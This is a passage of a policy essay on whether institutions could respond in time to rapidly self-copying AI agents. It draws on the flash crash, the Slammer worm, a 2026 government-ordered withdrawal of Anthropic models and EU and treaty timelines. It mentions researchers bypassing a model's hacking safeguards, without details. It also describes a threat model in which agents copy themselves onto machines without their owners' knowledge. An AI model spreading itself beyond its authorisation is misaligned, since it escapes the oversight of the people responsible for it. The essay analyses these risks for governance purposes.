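| The pauses cover all listed shares | 13 months |
| The SEC approves price limits to replace the pauses | 2 years |
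| The price limits take effect for the first group of shares | Almost 3 years |
| The SEC makes the price limits permanent | Almost 9 years |

The first new rule stopped trading in a share on every US exchange for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 percent within the previous five. The SEC (2010) announced it on 10 June as a trial that would run until December. The CFTC (2010) and SEC staffs did not publish their full explanation of the crash until 1 October. The SEC could act almost four months earlier because the rule responded to price movements regardless of their cause. A cap on the number of running agents would likewise not depend on knowing why their number was growing.

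The response took only five weeks partly because the necessary institutions already existed. The SEC's chairman could call the heads of the exchanges to a meeting, and the exchanges wrote the proposed rules themselves. A regulator that first had to find out who was running the software and then obtain legal power over them would have taken much longer.

The temporary rule stopped trading only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could trigger it. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the price limits that replaced it were meant to prevent such trades. They set a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price doesn't return to the band within 15 seconds. The exchanges filed the plan for these limits in April 2011, and the SEC made it permanent eight years later with its *Joint Industry Plan;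 Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). In 2026 the exchanges were still working to extend the plan, with a proposal to the SEC to cover overnight trading in two phases.

Temporary rules protected the market for most of this long process, and officials could correct them after seeing how they worked. This approach would be less useful against a population of digital agents that could fill the available hardware in a day, because the first temporary rules would have to be in place before officials had any experience to learn from.

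The SEC also lowered the first trigger for an automatic market-wide halt from 10 to 7 percent. Falling share prices first set off the new trigger in March 2020, and did so on four days that month. Each time, the exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. They were less successful with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. About 5,000 options trades went through after the halts had begun, and the exchanges had to void them. The SEC concluded that the halts had worked as designed and didn't appear to have done harm, but it found the evidence inconclusive on whether they had calmed the market.

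### How far the comparison applies to digital agents

In both events, people reacted too slowly, so the outcome depended on what someone had installed beforehand. But Slammer and the flash crash differ in so many other ways that comparing them proves little by itself.

Comparisons within each event are more informative. The Slammer worm could infect only computers that lacked Microsoft's fix. In the flash crash, prices of E-Mini futures began to recover within seconds of the trading pause, while some shares that had no common pause kept falling for several more minutes. The evidence from the crash is weaker because shares and futures have different buyers and the trouble in shares began later.

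Slammer grew without selection. Its copies all behaved alike, so one filter could block them all. Moore and colleagues describe the conditions for filtering as ideal, since the worm's traffic was easy to distinguish and used a channel that little essential traffic needed. If the worm had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm did. Digital agents could be harder to filter, because their successors might differ from them and harmful agents might run on the same services as useful ones.

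The doubling time fell by a factor of about 260 in the 18 months between Code Red and Slammer because somebody wrote a different program, not because of selection among copies. Defenders who had planned for another worm as slow as Code Red would have been unprepared, however accurately they had measured Code Red's speed.

The flash crash shows how quickly programs can drive one another to extremes when each reacts to what the others do. It isn't a case of population growth, because trading programs don't reproduce. That kind of disturbance can end when outside buyers return, which is why a pause of a few seconds may have been enough. A population of agents that had filled every machine would still be there after a pause. A halt on copying would have to last until people had decided what to do next. If that took five weeks, as the first new trading rule did, software that doubled every hour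 could in principle double 840 times without a halt. Owners could keep their existing agents running during the halt, but those who wanted more would lose business and press for it to end early.

The greatest difference may be who can impose the halt. Every E-Mini trade goes through one exchange, so that exchange's software could stop them all. Shares trade on several exchanges, which needed a common regulator to make them pause together. Nobody had the power to stop Slammer across the internet. Agents in a single company's data centre are much like the E-Mini traders, while copies of an openly published model on private machines are closer to Slammer.

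Agents that customers run on rented machines fall between these extremes. A few large cloud companies could install the same cap on copying. But a customer who reaches one provider's limit can rent machines from another, unlike a trader, who can't buy an E-Mini elsewhere while the exchange is closed. Most providers would therefore need to have a cap in force before rapid copying began.

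## Government and company responses to AI, from days to decades

Governments have taken anywhere from days to more than a decade to respond to AI, though they have not yet had to cap copying. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models within four days of their release. Talks on autonomous weapons lasted 13 years before governments agreed to start drafting rules. Some of these delays came from noticing the problem, some from deciding what to do and some from enforcing the decision.

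### A withdrawal within four days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that protect software. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

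The times in the table come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Time in June and July 2026 (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon tells senior officials about the bypass |
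| Friday 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an order under export-control law |
| About 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The government took two days to notice the problem, and may have done so by luck. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary. Axios describes a more deliberate warning, with Amazon and at least five other companies calling officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. In both accounts the government learned of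 the problem from companies. But some officials were already worried, and the National Security Agency had reportedly been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

The decision took about a day, and enforcement took less than five hours. Commerce could move that fast because it already had the power to send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence for a particular export from then on. It can do this without first publishing a draft rule or inviting comments (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, though never one this broad. Commerce also didn't have to wait for legislation, because Congress had passed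 the law behind these letters eight years earlier, in 2018.

Enforcement was also easy because one known company offered the models, under known names, on servers that it and its cloud partners controlled. The company faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

The order barred access only for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. A company that could verify nationality might have kept serving Americans.

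### The price of deciding in a day

It is doubtful that the bypass justified the order. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software weaknesses that Fable had identified. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside cybersecurity experts also told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same problem, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). A US official said the government had run its own tests. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

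The legal basis was uncertain too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries but applied to all foreign nationals. It is also unclear what Anthropic would be exporting, because a person who sends Fable a question never receives its weights or source code. When a company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, the models had been offline for 11 days.

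A mistake of this kind is tolerable if officials can easily reverse it. Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and users regained access to the models after 19 days. The new filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often than the old one did. If officials had ordered a company to delete its only copy of a model, a day would have been far too little time to decide.

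Some changes after the episode could make the next response faster and more accurate. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The proposed score depends on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work an attacker must put in and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale would have let officials compare Fable with GPT-5.5 before acting. Anthropic also promised to have a team monitor reports of bypasses around the clock and to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

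That early access may be more useful than a faster withdrawal, because it lets officials object before anyone starts using a model. An official told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. The Center for American Progress calls this de facto licensing under a framework that is voluntary only in name.

### What the order could not reach

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, people around the world could have downloaded them by the time the order came. Commerce would also have lacked the legal power to intervene, because the export regulations exempt software that is available to the public without restriction. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists posting on a public website as one way to make software available like this. The government can make exceptions, as it has for certain encryption software and for files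 used to make guns. An exception for model weights would discourage later publication but would not recall existing copies.

An earlier rule had the same gap. In January 2025 the Biden administration put some model weights under export control, but according to the National Law Review, the rule did not cover published models, except for some versions that developers had substantially retrained. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

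The order also did not cover similar models from other developers. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same weaknesses that Fable could. To limit a whole class of agents, officials would have needed an order for each American developer and the cooperation of foreign governments.

An agent that had already copied itself onto other people's machines would be even harder to stop with a letter to its developer. Officials would first have to find the machines, and many of the owners might not know the agent was running on them.

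### Seven years for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI according to its use and the risk it poses. The table draws on a European Commission (2024) press release and the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, with later dates from Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

| Date | Step | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | |
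| December 2023 | Negotiators reach political agreement | 2 years 8 months |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as in education and employment, apply | 6 years 7 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply | 7 years 3 months |

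The European Parliament and the member states took a little over three years to turn the proposed AI Act into law, and the law then takes another four years to apply in full. The second delay was partly deliberate, because staged dates give companies time to change their products and national authorities time to prepare. *Application of the AI Act*, a guide from the Belgian regulator BIPT, lists stages that begin 6, 12, 24 and 28 months after the Act entered into force, with the last high-risk rules applying later.

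The technology also changed while lawmakers negotiated. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the Commission made its proposal, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models. A faster process might have produced a law without those rules.

The high-risk rules were originally due on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 (Council of the European Union, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), the Commission proposed postponing them because technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records the proposal's adoption on 29 June 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The process took just over eight months, including four weeks at the end for signing, publishing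 and waiting for the law to take effect.

The institutions that took 39 months to pass the Act amended it in about a fifth of that time. The amending law was narrower, and negotiators knew that the old rules would apply on a fixed date if they failed to agree. It also imposed new restrictions, including a ban on using AI to create child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the amending law.

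None of these rules limits how many copies of a model a company may run. The Act is relevant mainly because it shows how long it takes to create a new legal power. Once the power exists, officials may be able to use it much faster. For example, the Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

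Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human input. The Science Diplomat reported that states agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for them, after 13 years of discussion that began at a UN arms conference in Geneva. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding.

In this case, states noticed the problem quickly. They started talking well before such weapons were common, and had agreed on a set of general principles by 2019. They have spent nearly all the time since 2013 deciding what to do, and enforcement hasn't begun. Even if the experts finish on schedule, 15 years will have passed before there is a text to sign. Governments would then have to ratify it and find a way to check that others comply.

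The delay came mostly from disagreement among governments rather than the effort of writing rules. The conference decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. A government that expects to benefit from autonomous weapons has reason to keep negotiating while it develops them. It also has reason to distrust its rivals, because a remotely piloted weapon may need only a software change to attack on its own, and inspectors could easily miss that change.

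A treaty to limit the copying of digital agents would face a similar problem, because each government would have to give up an economic or military advantage without being sure that its rivals had done the same.

### Agreements among companies

A company's managers can change its policy without a vote in parliament. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that the limits would change over time, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

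The proposal needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. Better predictions lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for models.

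Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it more capable without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

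I think Kaplan's objection is serious. In the simulated market that charged agents for each token, selection improved the traits that were priced and ruined the rest. Developers competing under a perplexity limit would have a similar incentive to improve whatever the limit didn't cover.

A better measure would still leave the number of copies unrestricted. Developers could fill every available chip with models just under the limit, and customers could keep choosing among them. But a limit on ability could delay more capable types, which might give institutions time to address copying separately.

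Companies must also consider competition law, because an agreement among rivals to hold back a product can look like a cartel. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

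Whatever its merits, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to slow any negotiation over limits. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, most of the competition experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might come sooner than a new law. A government could also impose the limit itself, so that companies wouldn't have to agree on it among themselves.

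A company can let outsiders monitor its work without reaching an agreement with its rivals. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. About a month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

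Evaluators who work inside a laboratory could learn of a dangerous change before release, instead of days afterwards from a rival or an investor. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication, which could use up some of the time saved. Someone with authority over the company must still read the findings and decide what to do.

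### Whether AI could speed up institutions

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought, argues that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade. It gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis, which would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days if the events of the past hundred years had happened ten times as fast. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the participants had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

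If everything sped up equally, the outcome would be the same, but people would still think and talk at their old speed, and parliaments would keep their usual schedules. Forethought compares this to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Institutions can use AI too, and Forethought itself provides much of the argument for this. AI forecasters could warn officials earlier, and AI advisers could draft laws and predict their effects. AI delegates could negotiate using secret information and then erase everything except the agreed deal from memory, so neither side would have to reveal its weaknesses. Better monitoring could let governments verify a treaty without opening every secret site, much as Shulman's inspection teams would.

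How much time this would save depends on the parts that AI leaves unchanged. Suppose a response takes time T, and AI makes a fraction f of the work k times as fast. The new time is

T × (1 − f + f/k)

If AI did half the work of the EU's postponement ten times as fast, the process would take about four and a half months instead of eight. The same speedup would cut the 39 months needed to pass the AI Act to 21. To get that below nine months, AI would have to do at least 77 percent of the work, even if it did its share instantly.

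AI could probably save institutions time on drafting, translation, testing and monitoring. A model could compare thousands of comments on a proposed rule overnight. If a cloud provider gave access to its records, a model could also check them every minute for unusual copying.

Persuading enough people to vote yes takes longer than the vote, and may depend on whether they accept who gains and who loses. Better analysis can help when the parties disagree about facts, as Commerce and Anthropic did about Fable. It helps much less when they understand each other but want different things, as some states seem to in the talks on autonomous weapons.

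Officials could act faster by issuing orders without consulting anyone or giving reasons, as they largely did in June. Anthropic obeyed the June order but objected to the process, while agreeing that the government should be able to block unsafe models. If a government often acted this way, it might face more lawsuits and attempts at evasion, so later orders could take longer to enforce.

Trust in AI systems takes time to build. Checking whether a model's one-year forecasts are reliable, for example, takes a year. Forethought also notes that security and purchasing rules often prevent civil servants in sensitive jobs from using the best models. Leaders may ignore good advice they dislike, and replacing them can take years because most political terms are that long. Forethought doubts that even superintelligent AI would dramatically speed up the negotiation of some treaties and new institutions.

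It therefore recommends starting the slow parts early. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power to a 20 percent chance of having all of it. They could agree to share power while neither knew who would win. Once one side was clearly ahead, it would have little reason to sign, so a delay would make agreement harder to reach no matter how fast the two sides then worked.

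Governments could also agree now on a signal that would put emergency rules into effect. Forethought suggests using the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. A clear threshold would help because a series of modest advances might never seem alarming enough to prompt a decision. However, someone would have to measure AI's share of the work, and companies might dispute the result if it triggered costly rules.

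Governments could also slow the technology down by requiring tests before release, which would set a minimum generation time for new models. The tests would not slow agents that changed by rewriting their prompts or imitating one another, unless the law covered those changes too.

### Responses measured in hardware doublings

Once agents fill the available machines, their number can grow only as fast as the hardware, which has recently doubled about every nine months. A response that takes nine months therefore has to deal with up to twice as many agents as when it started, and one that takes 39 months has to deal with up to 20 times as many. The table converts the times in this section at that rate. For the autonomous weapons talks, the conversion only compares lengths of time, because hardware did not grow at a steady rate throughout those 13 years.

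| Response | Start of the count | Time taken | Nine-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Release | 3.5 days | 0.01 |
| Return of both models | Withdrawal | 19 days | 0.07 |
| US executive order on advanced AI | Announcement of the first Mythos model in April 2026 | About 2 months | 0.2 |
| EU postponement of high-risk rules | Commission proposal | 8 months | 0.9 |
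| EU ban on AI-made sexual abuse images | Commission proposal | 12 months | 1.4 |
| First bans under the AI Act | Commission proposal | 3 years 9 months | 5 |
| AI Act rules for general-purpose models | Commission proposal | 4 years 3 months | 5.7 |
| Last high-risk rules under the AI Act | Commission proposal | 7 years 3 months | 9.7 |
| Agreement to draft rules on autonomous weapons | Start of talks | 13 years | 17 |

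The first four responses arrived within one doubling. Commerce let the models return and the EU postponed its rules, which both relaxed restrictions. The other two, the withdrawal and the executive order that created the voluntary framework for testing models before release, came from the US executive branch. No new legislation or international agreement restricting AI arrived within that time.

The EU's 16-month postponement, from August 2026 to December 2027, also misses the deadline if capacity to run agents keeps doubling every five and a half months, as it did in the year to mid-2026. The delay is longer than one doubling even at the slower rate. Computing power would grow about 3.4-fold at that rate before the postponement ends.

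Even a response as fast as the June withdrawal, which came about a day after Amazon's warning, would be too slow for agents that doubled every hour and had idle machines to run on. A limit on such growth would have to be in place before it started, as the exchange's automatic pause was before the flash crash.

If growth is slower, governments could create the legal power in advance, as Congress did with export controls. Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should give it proper standards and a defined process. Such a law might take several doublings to pass, but an order under it could take effect within hours.
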